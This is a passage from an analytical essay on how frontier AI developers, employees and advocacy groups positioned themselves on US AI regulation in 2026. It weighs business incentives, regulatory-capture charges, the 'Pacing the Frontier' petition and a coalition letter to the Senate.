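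The companies' businesses explain some of these positions. Meta's plan would give the government information but let Meta choose the release date. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. If that lead were three months, a one-month review would use up a third of it, at least in products on sale, though the government could still use the unreleased model for defence. Google is a listed company that already pays auditors to check its accounts every year. The audits it proposes would at first cover only whether a developer had followed its own stated process. Large companies are used to that kind of check, and it provides little evidence of whether the process works.

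But business models don't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI disagree. Both earn their money mainly by selling access to closed models, often to the same customers, and both have been preparing to go public. Yet Anthropic wants an agency that can block a release, and OpenAI has left that question open. They also split in Massachusetts, where Anthropic endorsed a bill requiring independent tests every six months, public reports and civil penalties, while OpenAI backed a version without them.

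According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), the government used export controls in the summer of 2026 to force two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks, after a dispute over how serious a security flaw was. Amodei renewed the call for government intervention in September. Anthropic's support for such powers is more believable than it would be from a company that had never lost revenue to them. But Anthropic disputed the government's judgement in the one case where it applied to Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about the proposal.

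### The charge that leading developers want to hold back rivals

Critics have a simpler explanation for the developers' requests, that companies are shaping the rules to protect themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has suggested that heavier scrutiny of open models could amount to this kind of regulatory capture. Some oil executives suspected a similar motive behind the methane limits, to raise rivals' costs. Here the rivals are developers that give their models away.

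Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected specifically to Amodei's proposal that leading labs agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help and a waiver of antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from making such agreements. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote Gomez's reply that the rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own reason to object. But the argument is just as strong whoever makes it, because firms allowed to agree on limits to the pace of progress could also use them to hold back a faster newcomer.

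The developers reply that their proposals don't fit the accusation. Amodei wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect US developers from competition, and he opposed such a ban because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and was encouraged by industry proposals to exempt less capable models made by start-ups and universities. OpenAI said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework that could evaluate new models quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could act on safety without an antitrust exemption.

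Amodei's opposition to a ban is fairly good evidence that his company isn't interested only in blocking rivals, because such a company would have welcomed one. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the company favors rules that would hinder rivals in subtler ways. A capability threshold spares a start-up until it becomes good enough to compete, which is when an established developer would most like to slow it down. If a model fails whenever users can strip out its safeguards, open models might never pass, and a test that applies equally to everyone would in effect ban them. Amodei's answer is that testing should reveal whether open models are riskier, which is reasonable as long as someone other than his company designs the tests.

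Of Amodei's requests, the call to stop industrial-scale distillation most clearly serves Anthropic's revenue, since Anthropic says Chinese labs copied Claude this way. Anthropic could be right about the national security risk and still profit from stopping distillation.

The disagreement among the five is also evidence against a coordinated attempt at capture. Companies that had agreed on a scheme to exclude rivals would presumably ask for the same regulator, though each may want the one that suits it best. This suspicion applies most strongly to Google's industry-funded body, because the companies it supervises would pay for it. Officials can reduce the risk under any of the five plans by keeping government control of the thresholds and tests and publishing the reasons for both.

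### What employees and advocacy groups risked

On 28 July, four days after the open-weight statement, employees of the same companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Decoder reports that they wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, not a pause, and that they disagreed among themselves about much else.

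A copy of the list from that day, which akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the total passed 1,200 the next day, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August.

Most of the employees who signed probably risked little. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's endorsement, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their company's leaders. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed too, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had spoken of the need to slow down. Meta's 62 signatories had more reason to worry because their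 company rejects pre-release review and warns against even a month's delay, though its chief AI scientist also signed.

Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names from the public list. Some may have feared their employers, and others may only have wanted privacy. Anonymity protects them, but it also means officials can't ask them questions.

The petition is still useful evidence about how close AI research is to being automated. The signatories stated that leading companies believe they are close to automating it, and that models' abilities could then grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. Employees of those companies are in a better position to know this than outsiders. But the claim could also benefit their employers, since a developer about to sell shares gains if investors think its technology is that powerful. An official could test the claim by asking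 the companies for records of how much research their models already do.

Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice for an employee than signing. Jacob Coxon, whose name is on the July list among Anthropic's staff, left the company in September with a warning that AI threatened humanity. Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. The resignation suggests that Coxon believed the warning, since few people would otherwise give up a job at a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, but it doesn't prove the warning correct.

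On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 19 other organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further. They argued that the companies' voluntary promises go only as far as the companies allow, which is consistent with the scores for the White House commitments.

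None of these organisations would have to comply with the standards, and none has cost records. Several, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI, work mainly on AI and would probably sign almost any letter asking for stricter rules. Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies work on a much wider range of issues, so their signatures are somewhat more informative, if only as evidence that concern has spread beyond specialists. An industry-funded campaign had already targeted one of the individuals, Alex Bores, for supporting regulation.

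The groups and Cohere both objected to leading labs writing the standards themselves, although the groups want stricter rules than most developers do and Cohere signed the open-weight statement against premature rules. Neither had an obvious reason to help the other, so an official drafting a frontier AI rule can give their agreement more weight than the 270 names on the open-weight statement, at least on who should write the tests.
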